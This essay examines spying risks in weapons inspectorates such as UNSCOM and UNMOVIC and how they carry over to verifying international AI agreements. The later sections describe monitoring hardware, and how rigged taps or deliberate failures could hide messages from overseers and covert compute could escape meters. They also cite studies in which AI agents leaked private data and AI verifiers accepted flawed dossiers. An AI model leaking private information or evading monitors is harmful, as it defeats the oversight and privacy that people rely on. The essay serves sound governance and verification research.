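UNSCOM often lost the advantage of surprise, though this does not prove that Iraq had a spy on its staff. A convoy that left as inspectors approached could have been responding to a radio call from an Iraqi car following them. A site that emptied before the team set out would be more suspicious. Butler reported in December 1998 that Iraqis had cleared some sites before his inspectors arrived, but after seven years of inspections Iraqi officials may have been good at guessing where he would look.

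UNSCOM responded by eavesdropping on Iraq, while UNMOVIC told fewer of its own people where teams were going. UNMOVIC seems to have kept its plans secret, but the comparison is imperfect because Iraq was under threat of invasion by then and may have had less to move.

### How theft can wreck an agreement

In Coe and Vaynman's model, stealing inspection plans and stealing an inspected state's secrets do different kinds of damage. In the earlier example, inspections needed at least a 41% chance of catching an attempt to arm to deter it. Suppose they would normally catch half of all attempts, but the inspected state steals the inspectors' questions and so can hide a quarter of what they would have found. The chance of detection then falls to about 38%, which makes cheating worthwhile.

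Suppose the plans stay secret, but the other side steals the inspectorate's files on the inspected state. An attack was worth 5.8 to the attacker with inspections alone. If the files raise that to 6.4, it exceeds the limit of about 6.3, above which no agreement can satisfy both sides.

The inspected state may cooperate less even if nobody has stolen anything, since it has to judge the risk in advance. In a 2021 letter to the IAEA, Iran wrote that access to classified information about a country's nuclear sites directly concerned its national security. Iranian officials were still complaining about leaks in November 2026, according to Sputnik. A government that fears leaks, or uses that fear as an excuse, has a reason to declare as little as it can.

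An inspectorate can reduce the risk from spying by improving its computer security and by storing less sensitive information. A hacker who breaks into the IAEA's network in Vienna won't find drawings that a state has kept at its own plant.

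## Whether inspectors on loan from governments can be loyal to the inspectorate

A government with an official working in an inspectorate can get information from that official without breaking into the inspectorate's computers. The UN Charter makes international staff answerable only to the organisation, but an official on loan usually has a job and a pension at home and hopes to be promoted there. Most such officials are probably honest, but neither the inspectorate nor the inspected state has a good way to identify those who are not.

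### What the Charter and the oath require

Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or receive instructions from any government, and commits governments not to try to influence them. Under Article 101, the Secretary-General appoints the staff and must put efficiency, competence and integrity first, while also recruiting from as many parts of the world as possible.

A bulletin from the United Nations (2016) turns these articles into rules for staff. New staff sign a declaration that they will act "with the interests of the United Nations only in view". They may not accept pay from any government, including help with housing. They may not tell a government anything unpublished that they have learned through their work, unless they have authorisation or doing so is a normal part of their job. The duty of secrecy continues after they leave, but the only penalty the bulletin mentions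 for former staff is a note in their file to stop the UN from hiring them again.

These rules cover people who hold a UN letter of appointment. UNSCOM's experts on loan had no such letter, so the commission had to rely on separate pledges.

### Who pays, who promotes and where the inspector returns

Today the UN itself pays the officials it borrows. According to the United Nations' *Secondment from government service*, part of a staffing manual, these officials keep their pension and promotion rights and the right to return to their government jobs. Serving soldiers and police officers whom the UN hires always come on these terms. Their government has to agree to the loan and to every extension.

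Suppose an army chemist joins an inspectorate for three years and then returns to the army for another twenty. The UN pays her during the loan, but if she reports something that embarrasses her government, it can refuse to extend the loan or pass her over for promotion after she returns. The government never has to give her an instruction, so it would be hard to show that it had broken Article 100.

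The United Nations' revised *Standards of conduct for the international civil service* says that secondees must be as independent as other staff, and that governments should not interfere in careers at the UN. But it can't stop an army from deciding which of its own officers to promote, including those on loan to the UN.

UNSCOM's arrangement was weaker, because governments also paid the salaries. Its spokesman, Ewen Buchanan, said in *Yale-UN Oral History Interview* (Krasno, 2001) that he had already left the British Foreign Office when a former colleague offered him the job and said the Foreign Office would pay him for it.

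UNSCOM's experts signed statements of loyalty and promised not to pass information to the governments that paid them. In February 1998 The Washington Post reported that it was "no secret" that some of them passed on information anyway, as quoted in *Inspectors or spies* (1998), a partisan article from the World Socialist Web Site. Krasno mentioned that Ekéus had accepted that some information might reach the experts' home governments, and Buchanan added that this was "impossible to police".

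Buchanan also thought that people had made too much of the spying, and that the charge was unfair to thousands of colleagues who had done hard and sometimes dangerous work. It probably was unfair to most of them. But UNSCOM had made it hard for honest inspectors to clear their names. In 1992 it refused to disclose the backgrounds of any of its 900 experts, according to the Los Angeles Times (1992). The secrecy may have protected them, but it also left Iraq unable to tell a university chemist from an intelligence officer.

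A security clearance can tie an inspector to a government even more closely than a salary. According to Ritter, operators of the 1998 interception equipment needed an American clearance. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand recognise one another's clearances under a 1948 signals intelligence agreement. An intelligence analyst told Vest and Madsen to think of the NSA as "one office with five branches". The Australian specialist who worked on the intercepts was therefore not a complete outsider to the Americans, and they thought he probably came from Australia's eavesdropping agency.

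If Ritter was right, the clearance rule let Washington decide whom UNSCOM could assign to its own operation, so Butler could not have sent a Russian or an Egyptian to check the work. Even the British had reason to distrust Washington. A British intelligence officer told Vest and Madsen that his colleagues resented the NSA for breaking a secret UN code that British and French peacekeepers had used in Bosnia.

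### Yakimetz: a secondee who broke with his government

Vladimir Yakimetz was a Soviet official, not a weapons inspector, but his case tested what happens when an official on loan has openly divided loyalties. He joined the UN in 1977 to revise Russian translations and later moved to an office that planned its programmes. His last contract described him as on secondment from the Soviet government and ran until 26 December 1983.

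On 8 February that year, Yakimetz's superior told him he planned to request another extension of Yakimetz's contract. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he resigned from his Soviet posts. In October he asked the UN to extend his contract or, preferably, give him a permanent appointment. The General Assembly had decided that staff with five years of good service should receive "every reasonable consideration" for such an appointment. In November the Secretary-General's office refused the extension.

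The Secretary-General's executive assistant explained to The New York Times that Soviet consent was essential and that "the Soviets refused", according to the International Court of Justice's *The Court gives its Advisory Opinion on an Application for Review* (1987). Another senior official wrote to the newspaper that a person "on loan returns to his government unless that government agrees otherwise".

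The UN's staff tribunal ruled against Yakimetz, holding that the UN could not renew a secondment without the lending government's consent and that he had no right to expect a new job. But it saw no legal bar to the Secretary-General offering him a career appointment. In May 1987 the International Court of Justice decided by eleven votes to three that the tribunal had made no error of law about the Charter. The Court added that it was not retrying the case. In Schwebel (1987), *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, one of the three dissenters indicated that he did not think the tribunal's judgment was sound, even where he voted with the majority.

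An official on loan who puts the organisation ahead of his government may lose his place in both. The head of the organisation can give him a new appointment, but that means a quarrel with a member state. Breaking with one government also doesn't make an inspector neutral. Yakimetz wanted to settle in the United States, and if he had been inspecting missiles, Soviet officials would have asked whether he was now trying to please the Americans.

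### The American loyalty programme

For more than thirty years the US government investigated Americans who wanted to work at the UN. President Truman started the programme by executive order in January 1953. The order's title (Truman Library, *Executive Order 10422*) describes the programme as a way of giving information to the Secretary-General. The programme also covered other international bodies that agreed to take part, such as the World Health Organization (WHO).

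Under the programme described in the court ruling *David Ozonoff v. William P. Berzak* (Breyer, 1984), officials searched government files, including the FBI's. If they found anything "derogatory", the FBI carried out a full investigation and a special board heard the applicant. The Secretary of State then told the organisation whether there was reasonable doubt about the applicant's loyalty to the United States. This was formally only advice, but an organisation was unlikely to hire an American whom Washington had called disloyal.

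David Ozonoff, a public health expert, went through this investigation in 1970 for a six-month job writing a study for WHO. It took several months and cleared him. When he applied again, WHO would not consider him until he submitted to another, so he sued. The appeals court ruled that the order violated his freedom of speech, because it discouraged applicants from joining groups or holding opinions that an investigator might dislike. It found that WHO jobs did not raise security concerns serious enough to justify this restriction.

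According to *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional* (Roy, 1986), another federal court went further in April 1986. It struck down the whole order and forbade the government to report to any international organisation on the loyalty of any American citizen.

The programme tested loyalty to the United States, so it would have been little use against the kind of spying Iraq complained about. A CIA officer working undercover at UNSCOM would have passed easily, and an American who was more loyal to the UN than to her own government might have had more trouble.

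### What an inspectorate can check for itself

An inspectorate can interview candidates, telephone former employers and confirm degrees with universities. But it has no police files or security service to search for debts, foreign contacts or a false career history. When recruiting in 2002, UNMOVIC did not always make even the simple checks.

That November The Washington Post reported on Jack McGeorge, an American munitions expert waiting in New York to leave for Iraq. A web search had shown that he had led sadomasochism clubs. He said he had never hidden this, and offered to resign. UNMOVIC considered his private life irrelevant, but the story also revealed that nobody had checked the background of any inspector. "We do not have the capability to do that," Buchanan said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Include Man With Leadership Role in Sex Fetish Clubs*.

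UNMOVIC may have assumed that governments were checking candidates' backgrounds. The State Department had recommended McGeorge, but said it had only forwarded names. Sengupta (2002), *UN struggles to explain away presence of weapons inspector with S&M fetish*, reports that an American official confirmed there had been no background check. The 1986 ruling may have made American officials reluctant to comment on anyone's loyalty, but it did not require them to recommend people they knew little about.

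CNN (2002) reported that all the candidates came through their own governments. The Los Angeles Times reported more precisely that governments had recommended half of the first 100 inspectors and the other half had applied directly. Direct applicants owe their governments less, but the inspectorate has to check them without help.

McGeorge was open about his private life, so it would have been hard to blackmail him over it. Iraq was more interested in his career. He had been a Marine and had worked for the Secret Service, which protects American presidents. An Iraqi official asked how many others "of these types" the Americans were getting into the mission. UNMOVIC could not have given a reliable answer. Blix said he could not rule out spies on his team, according to a Reuters report relayed by the Institute for Public Accuracy.

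More help from governments would have solved only part of this. A national security service can discover that a candidate has large debts or has worked for a foreign power, but it has no reason to reveal that he works for the service itself. It can also reject a candidate for political reasons. If it finds something embarrassing about him, it can recommend him anyway and keep the file, which his government could use to threaten him once he works for the inspectorate.

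The inspected state could check the names of proposed inspectors as well, as the INF Treaty allowed. It has the strongest motive to find a spy, but an equally strong motive to reject anyone who is good at finding weapons.

### Why inspectorates still borrow people

Paul Hatt, a British defence official who served as an UNSCOM commissioner for about three years, saw the value of lent experts. Hatt (2001), *Misunderestimated Arms Control*, argues that military people know how an agent becomes a weapon and people from industry know how a factory really runs. Inspectorates have to work to a high standard from the start, so they can't spend years training new graduates. Hatt was not a neutral witness, because his own ministry lent UNSCOM staff, but few other employers could have supplied those skills.

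Recent experience also matters, because someone who left a weapons laboratory fifteen years ago may not recognise the equipment its scientists use now. Hatt expected intelligence analysts to keep in touch with their old agencies and thought this could bring in new information. He wanted the inspectorate to pay the analysts, and its leaders to allow for the national ties that would remain despite this.

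An inspectorate that refuses to borrow experts may also have to send secret material elsewhere for analysis. UNSCOM gave the CIA dozens of Russian-made missile parts to analyse because, according to the Post article that the World Socialist Web Site quotes, no other country knew as much about the missiles as the United States. A missile engineer on loan might have examined some of them on UNSCOM's premises, under its supervision.

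### What the remedies cost

The table compares six ways to reduce the problem.

| Remedy | What it improves | What it costs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career staff | Inspectors have no government job to return to | Long-term salaries; expertise that ages | Patriotism and secret employers |
| Fixed terms | Expertise stays fresh, and a spy cannot remain for decades | Experienced people leave | Promises of a job at home |
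| Cooling-off periods | Secrets age before an inspector takes a sensitive job | Pay during the wait; fewer applicants | Private conversations |
| Mixed-nationality teams | Colleagues from rival countries can watch one another | Interpreters and slower work | Allies that share intelligence |
| Financial disclosure | Unexplained income becomes easier to spot | Privacy, and staff to check the forms | Rewards that come later or are not money |
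| Criminal liability at home | Selling secrets to a company or a third country becomes riskier | A suitable law in every country | Leaks that the home government wants |

For most of its history, the OPCW has employed staff on fixed terms, normally for no more than about seven years. This brings in people with recent experience, but everyone has to look for another job afterwards, and a chemical weapons specialist's most likely employer is a government. Under the UN's standards of conduct, governments should not put undue pressure on staff who are seeking work with them, but an informal hint about a future job would be very hard to prove.

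A cooling-off period, during which former inspectors could not take sensitive jobs, would delay such a reward. The UN's standards forbid former staff to misuse confidential information but set no general waiting period. An inspectorate that imposed one would probably have to pay inspectors while they waited. If 20 inspectors left each year on salaries of $150,000, paying them all in full for a year would cost $3 million. A similar wait before joining would keep out people who had just left an intelligence service, but also some of the best-qualified candidates.

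Hatt recommended scientists from all five permanent members of the Security Council and from many other countries, partly because governments would then accept their conclusions more readily. For security, the mix of alliances matters more than the number of nationalities, because an American, a Briton and an Australian on an UNSCOM team could all have held the same clearance.

The UN requires staff at director level and above to disclose their finances and those of their spouses and dependent children. Most inspectors rank lower, though the Secretary-General can extend the requirement to them. Financial disclosure might reveal a bribe, but it would not have revealed the patriotism that kept Ritter from taking his suspicions to Ekéus.

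Criminal law at home can weaken an inspector's loyalty to the inspectorate. The FBI, for example, investigated Ritter over his work with Israel. An inspector who fears prosecution for helping the inspectorate has a strong reason to ask his own government's permission first.

An inspectorate could reserve the jobs with the widest access, such as choosing sites and handling intelligence, for career staff who have resigned from government. It could borrow specialists for narrow technical questions and show them only the data they need. UNMOVIC did something like this with the missile experts it consulted in New York.

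## What AI inspectors could learn and how equipment can limit it

No international inspectorate for AI exists yet, but *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that inspectors could visit data centres to check their size and hardware, and AI developers to interview staff, read documents and training records, and possibly review code. The same access would be useful to a spy. Besides choosing its inspectors carefully, an inspectorate could use equipment that keeps them from seeing most secrets. Such equipment can protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, much better than it can protect ideas.

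### What a rival would want to know

Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, imagines an agreement under which the United States and China declare every AI training run above a certain size. To check the declarations, inspectors might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what passes over the network. Daley warns in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that the answers could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise computing power and which sites do national-security work. The table includes other secrets inspectors might come across.

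| Secret | Where an inspector might find it | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Files on servers and backups | The rival can run the model without training it |
| Training methods | Code, research notes, conversations with staff | The rival can train an equally good model with less computing |
| Chip numbers and usage | Equipment racks, logs, power meters | Shows how fast a country could start a large project, and what would slow it down |
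| Customer data | Questions and answers on the network | Business secrets and private lives |
| Military work | Job names, closed rooms, staff lists | Shows which sites to watch or attack |
| Security weaknesses | Guards' routines, network plans, outdated software | A way to break in after the inspectors leave |

Inspectors could encounter military secrets even at civilian sites, because a single cluster of chips may serve commercial customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

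### Copying a model and remembering an idea

Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, roughly as many as the Chinese model Kimi K2, and each takes up one byte. The weights then fill a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying them takes a little over two hours on a connection that carries one gigabit (a billion bits) per second, and about three months at one megabit (a million bits) per second.

A strict limit on outgoing data therefore gives a company time to notice a theft. The limit must cover all lines combined, since a hundred lines of one megabit per second each could carry the model out in a day. The limit is also hard to apply to a busy commercial service, because one megabit per second carries only about 125,000 characters of text each second, enough to answer perhaps 500 users at once. A separate line for inspectors could be much slower, because it would need to carry only short results.

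An inspector could also steal data without using the network, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte. The company would have to search inspectors and keep out their phones and laptops, much as Soviet and American escorts examined the other side's equipment at the airport.

None of this protects a training idea that fits on one page. A page of 3,000 characters is 24,000 bits, which a one-megabit-per-second line sends in about a fortieth of a second. An inspector who understands the page can also remember the idea and write it down at home.

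The problem would be worse under an agreement that restricted AI research itself, since inspectors would have to examine ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers how governments might check such restrictions. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to restrict AI training. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent conference papers, one promising option is for software to review the research and call in a person only when necessary. Fewer people would see each idea, but a reviewer investigating a suspicious case would still see the ideas involved.

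### Showing only the answer

Designers of nuclear warhead inspections have faced a similar problem. The radiation from a warhead can confirm that it is real, but a full measurement could also reveal how it is built. An information barrier is a radiation detector joined to a simple computer inside a sealed box. The host places a covered warhead next to the box, and the computer checks the measurement against an agreed property, such as a minimum amount of plutonium, or against a measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The inspector sees a green or red light, and the box erases the measurement. The X-ray machine at Votkinsk, whose tapes worried Soviet officials, had no such barrier.

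In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) describes the equivalent for AI, in which a computer runs agreed code on private data and reveals only the result. The table lists several ways to do this and how developed each was by late 2026.

| Method | What leaves the site | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing on AI chips | The result of approved code | On sale, but possibly not secure against a powerful state |
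| Re-running samples in a sealed room | Digital fingerprints and a verdict | Proposed; researchers have tested some parts |
| Cryptographic proofs | A proof that a statement is true | Working for models far smaller than the largest |
| An AI system that reads the data | A verdict | Proposed; current evidence on reliability is poor |

Some NVIDIA chips already offer confidential computing. The chip runs a program in a protected area that even the computer's owner should not be able to read, and signs a certificate stating what ran. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using confidential computing to test another country's model without seeing its weights, but warn that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced government. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds the technology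 better suited to checks on a single chip than to the largest training runs.

*Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a certificate shows which code ran, but not whether that code disclosed only what it should have. Both sides would still have to study the code beforehand.

### Re-running the work in a sealed room

Another method is to repeat some of the work that a company says its chips have done. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how rival governments could do this without taking confidential data off the site. Cankaya, who also works at MIRI, published the paper in 2026 as a working draft and asks experts to find its mistakes. Nobody has built the whole system.

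The design relies on hashes, which are digital fingerprints of data. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can alter the file without changing the hash or work out the file from the hash alone. If a company hands over a hash today, it cannot later substitute a different file without the inspectors noticing. The system would work as follows:

1. Devices called network taps copy the data passing between the AI servers and the outside world, and calculate hashes of it.
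2. The taps send only the hashes out of the building. The company keeps the data, and both sides keep the hashes.
3. Later, the inspectorate chooses some of the hashes at random.
4. The company puts the matching data into a sealed room inside its own data centre.
5. Each side has its own computers in the room. They check the data against the hashes, run the same work again and look for violations.
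6. If the two sides' computers agree, they release a short verdict. If they disagree, they release nothing and the two sides investigate.

Random checks can expose a large violation even if they cover little of the work. Suppose the inspectorate re-runs 1% of all jobs. If a company falsely describes 300 jobs, there is about a 5% chance that none is in the sample (0.99³⁰⁰). But a single forbidden request to an approved model has a 99% chance of being missed. Cankaya regards such misuse of permitted models as the hardest violation to catch.

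Re-running also requires the second result to match the first. Small differences in how chips carry out calculations can change an AI model's output. A cheat could blame a mismatch on these differences or use them to hide a message. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inspectors can reproduce the output exactly, even on different hardware, if they know enough about the original hardware and software. However, the company then has to reveal those details to the computers in the sealed room.

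In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues also propose re-running work on small clusters that both sides can guard. Scher and Thiergart called a computing facility that both sides trust "a tall order". Baker, Kulp and colleagues expect that states will eventually be able to build several independent layers of verification, but say that many of the technologies have not yet been built or tested under attack.

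### Proofs and AI readers

Cryptographic proofs could make the sealed room unnecessary. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that uses medical records to judge whether an employee is fit for work. The employer should be able to check that the records support the judgement without seeing them. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) describes proofs that could show that an AI chip is in an American data centre without revealing which one.

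Proving how a company trained a large model is much harder. Existing systems can handle models of up to about 13 billion parameters, less than a seventieth the size of the model in the copying example. One takes up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model, and training involves millions of passes.

In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose checking random training steps instead of proving every one. The company would use hashes to commit to its training plan in advance, and publish more hashes during training. They estimated in June 2026 that a working demonstration would take about three years and add roughly 2–10% to the cost of training. Baker and colleagues had reported an estimate that proofs would multiply the cost by about 500,000.

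The lower figure is a forecast for a system that does not exist, and its designers list 13 problems they still have to solve. The first version would also exclude models, such as Kimi K2, that use only a fraction of their weights for each word.

A proof works best for a precise rule, such as a limit on the amount of computing. Whether someone used a model to plan a fraud or design a weapon is much harder to express as a formula. An AI system could instead read the records in the sealed room and report only whether it found a violation. The two sides could then erase the AI system, which they cannot do to a human inspector's memory.

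The evidence so far gives little reason to rely on an AI system alone. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (2026) tested two AI verifiers on 24 altered dossiers about computer networks. Each dossier contained one visible defect, such as an outdated record or an observation that a later one contradicted. Both verifiers accepted all 24. They ran on GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.3 Codex Spark. Stronger models might do better, but an inspectorate would need to test those models on planted violations before relying on them. The study recommends fixed rules for defects that people can define precisely.

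AI systems also reveal things they should keep private. In *AgentPrivArena* (2026), five models working as agents leaked private information in 46.8% of cases on average. Telling them to respect privacy lowered this only to 43.0%. The best automatic audit of their work lowered it to 17.8%, which would still be far too high for an inspectorate.

A truthful explanation can also give away a secret. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes an AI system that must show that a bridge is unsafe. The system can do this honestly but choose evidence that also hints at neglected maintenance, which nobody had asked about. An AI inspector should therefore choose from a short list of fixed answers instead of writing a report.

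### Who can trust the box?

All these methods place equipment close to secrets. UNSCOM did the same when it accepted camera relays in which American technicians reportedly hid antennas. The host has to know that the equipment is not being used to spy, and the inspectors have to know that it does not give false results in the host's favour. Each side therefore has reason to worry if the other builds the equipment.

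The two sides can start by designing the device together. They agree on every part and line of code, and keep the design simple enough for engineers on both sides to understand. But agreeing on a design does not prove that the finished device matches it.

Random selection helps with this. Suppose the inspectors build ten identical devices. The host picks one at random to install and another to take apart in its own laboratory. If the inspectors have rigged five of the ten, the host has a 50% chance of dismantling a rigged one, and only a 28% chance of installing a rigged one while dismantling a clean one. If they have rigged just one, the risk of discovery falls to 10%, but so does the chance that the host installs it. If the host builds the devices, the inspectors choose instead.

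Neither side should use the dismantled device afterwards, because someone could have altered it in the laboratory. Both sides also have to guard the installed device, or someone could replace it.

This procedure fails if an engineer can take a rigged device apart and find nothing wrong. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing the distribution of tiny impurities in its silicon. The chip's layout stayed the same, and even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change. According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states would both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

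Cankaya's design doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. The inspectors' tap sends its hashes through an optical fibre, and a glass splitter gives the company an identical copy of the signal. The company calculates the same hashes from its own data, so it would notice if the tap sent anything else. A splitter can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together, which both sides can examine under a microscope. They can also remove a splitter without warning and take it to a laboratory.

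A rigged tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals. To prevent this, the company's equipment receives each signal and sends a fresh one at a random time. Another splitter returns a copy to the inspectors' device so the inspectors can check that the company has not changed the content.

Someone could also leak one bit at a time by deliberately making a device fail. At one failure a day, leaking a 24,000-bit page would take about 66 years, though a skilled thief could shorten this by compressing the text. The two sides would agree on how many failures to tolerate before investigating.

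The design is plausible in theory, but an attacker could build a copy and practise on it in secret. Cankaya describes the draft's analysis of possible attacks as "under-developed" and assumes that people or cameras will guard the equipment for as long as it is in use.

### When harmless data gives secrets away

Even if the equipment works perfectly, the information it releases may reveal more than either side intended. Daley argues that the analysis that helps inspectors detect a forbidden training run can also extract secrets from data that seems harmless. A series of certificates might show how often a laboratory runs experiments and, when combined with power use, satellite pictures and job advertisements, when its next model will be ready. A government could also keep the data and study it again years later with better AI.

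This has already happened with much simpler data. *Private Proofs of When and Where* mentions an investigation which found that presidential bodyguards had exposed the movements of heads of state by using the fitness app Strava.

Cankaya's design could have a similar weakness. A company may give inspectors labels for its hashed data to help them choose what to check, and one sample label identifies a reply as belonging to request number 294875228. If the company numbered its requests in order, a rival who saw the labels could subtract Monday's number from Tuesday's and learn how many requests the company had handled in a day. Using random numbers would prevent this, but someone would have to notice the problem before the inspections began.

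Daley proposes a test he calls filterability. A monitoring system must be able to separate the answer about compliance from everything else, and the inspected side must be able to check what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A promise that inspectors will ignore other secrets is not enough. Cankaya's splitters would meet part of the test by showing the company everything that leaves through the official line, but they would not show what the inspectors' government inferred from that data or learned from its own spies.

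Engineers can also try to reveal as little as possible beyond the answer, an approach called minimal disclosure. Daley cites recent work that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but he considers it still conjecture whether a whole inspection system could pass the test against a hostile state. He wants designers to test what happens when someone asks the same questions repeatedly and combines the answers with other data.

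Releasing less information leaves inspectors less certain. A power meter, for example, reveals much less than the data a chip is processing. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on how much hidden computing could escape such a meter. The limit falls about twentyfold if inspectors can also carry out a series of further checks, including reading the data that the chips processed. A company that refuses those checks protects its secrets, but inspectors then cannot rule out a much larger amount of hidden computing.

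Daley fears a cycle in which worries about spying lead a state to restrict access, and opponents of the agreement then point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more access, which makes the worries worse. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The two sides also had other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections.

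Any agreement reached soon would have to do without most of this equipment. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections can often substitute for missing technology, and Baker and colleagues think that interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with little preparation. But these methods depend on people walking through data centres and talking to researchers, and no device can stop an inspector from remembering an idea that a researcher might mention.

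## How an AI inspectorate could vet, divide and watch its own staff

Besides protective equipment, an AI inspectorate would need rules about whom it sends, what each person sees and whom they talk to afterwards. Draft agreements have begun to cover these questions but leave much of the detail for later.

### What the proposals provide

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban AI training runs that use more than 10²⁴ calculations and allow runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ only under monitoring. Nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 NVIDIA H100 chips outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored chips.

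The draft also provides for challenge inspections of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. Inspectors would come from approved lists, and both the host and the country requesting the inspection would have to accept them. The inspectorate would pass on only information relevant to the agreement.

UNMOVIC tried to keep national intelligence services at a distance, but this draft relies on them. The coalition's intelligence agencies would help find the world's AI chips, and the United States and China would each check compliance themselves. This arrangement is closer to the INF Treaty. It could suit the two leading countries because, as under that treaty, each could retaliate if the other abused its access. A smaller country with a large data centre would have less protection.

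Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. They leave much of the detail to annexes that negotiators would write later, just as each country settled the terms of its nuclear inspections separately with the IAEA. Those annexes would need rules on searches, notebooks and later jobs.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would start by testing models and try out inspections only in its fifth and last phase. He wants the inspections to cover only the largest clusters of chips and to protect trade secrets. The delay would give the agency time to find out whether its staff can keep smaller secrets before it sends them into data centres.

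### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

A few outsiders already work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The team's six members use Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

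In November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced assessors from METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. Two of the four published their terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz quotes more of Apollo's terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

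| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
| Access | Similar to an employee's | Agreed parts of training, testing and internal use | A handful of models, with selected tests and records |
| What the company can keep out of reports | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
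| What the evaluators can reveal about these limits | Whether the company redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | The conditions of the work and the effect of redactions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and how this affected the conclusions |

These arrangements show that AI companies will let outsiders see sensitive training records if the companies choose the outsiders and can remove secrets from their reports. They also show that removing secrets can remove important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) openly states its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it removed information that could help other AI developers.

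Readers of such a report have to trust the evaluators. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment. Trust would be even harder to establish for an international inspectorate. Chinese officials are unlikely to take an American evaluator's word that an American company is complying, and American officials would be just as wary of a Chinese evaluator.

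Critics also doubt how much the evaluators can see. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of OpenAI's four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Transluce itself describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

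Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. An accountant with such ties to the people being audited might have to withdraw from the audit.

None of this tells us much about hostile states. Intelligence officers can expect a promotion for passing their government the kind of company secrets that an evaluator can expect to be fired for leaking. Anthropic and OpenAI also invited their evaluators, and the arrangements are only weeks old. Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive tests of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for active deception. The scale's designers consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

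METR's internal habits may be a more useful precedent than its contracts. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and gives each unreleased model a codename, such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it writes. New employees practise answering awkward questions in mock interviews, and METR keeps a log of slips and near misses. It also praises staff for careful handling and encourages them to report possible lapses. Staff at an inspectorate would probably report fewer slips if it punished every one.

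### One visit to a declared data centre

Suppose a country has declared a data centre with 100,000 AI chips, under an agreement that bans training runs above a certain size. The inspectorate sends a team leader and three pairs of specialists: one pair to count chips, one to analyse usage records and one to interview staff.

The inspectorate draws each pair at random from a list of 20 specialists, shortly before the visit. This prevents a government from placing a chosen officer on a particular inspection, but a spy could still be drawn. If two of the 60 specialists are spies on different lists, a team has about a 19% chance of including at least one (1 − 0.9²). Over 12 visits, the chance that at least one team includes a spy rises to about 92%, though the spies cannot choose which sites they see. Random selection may also help the host, because it could leave out the specialist who knows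 the host's hardware best.

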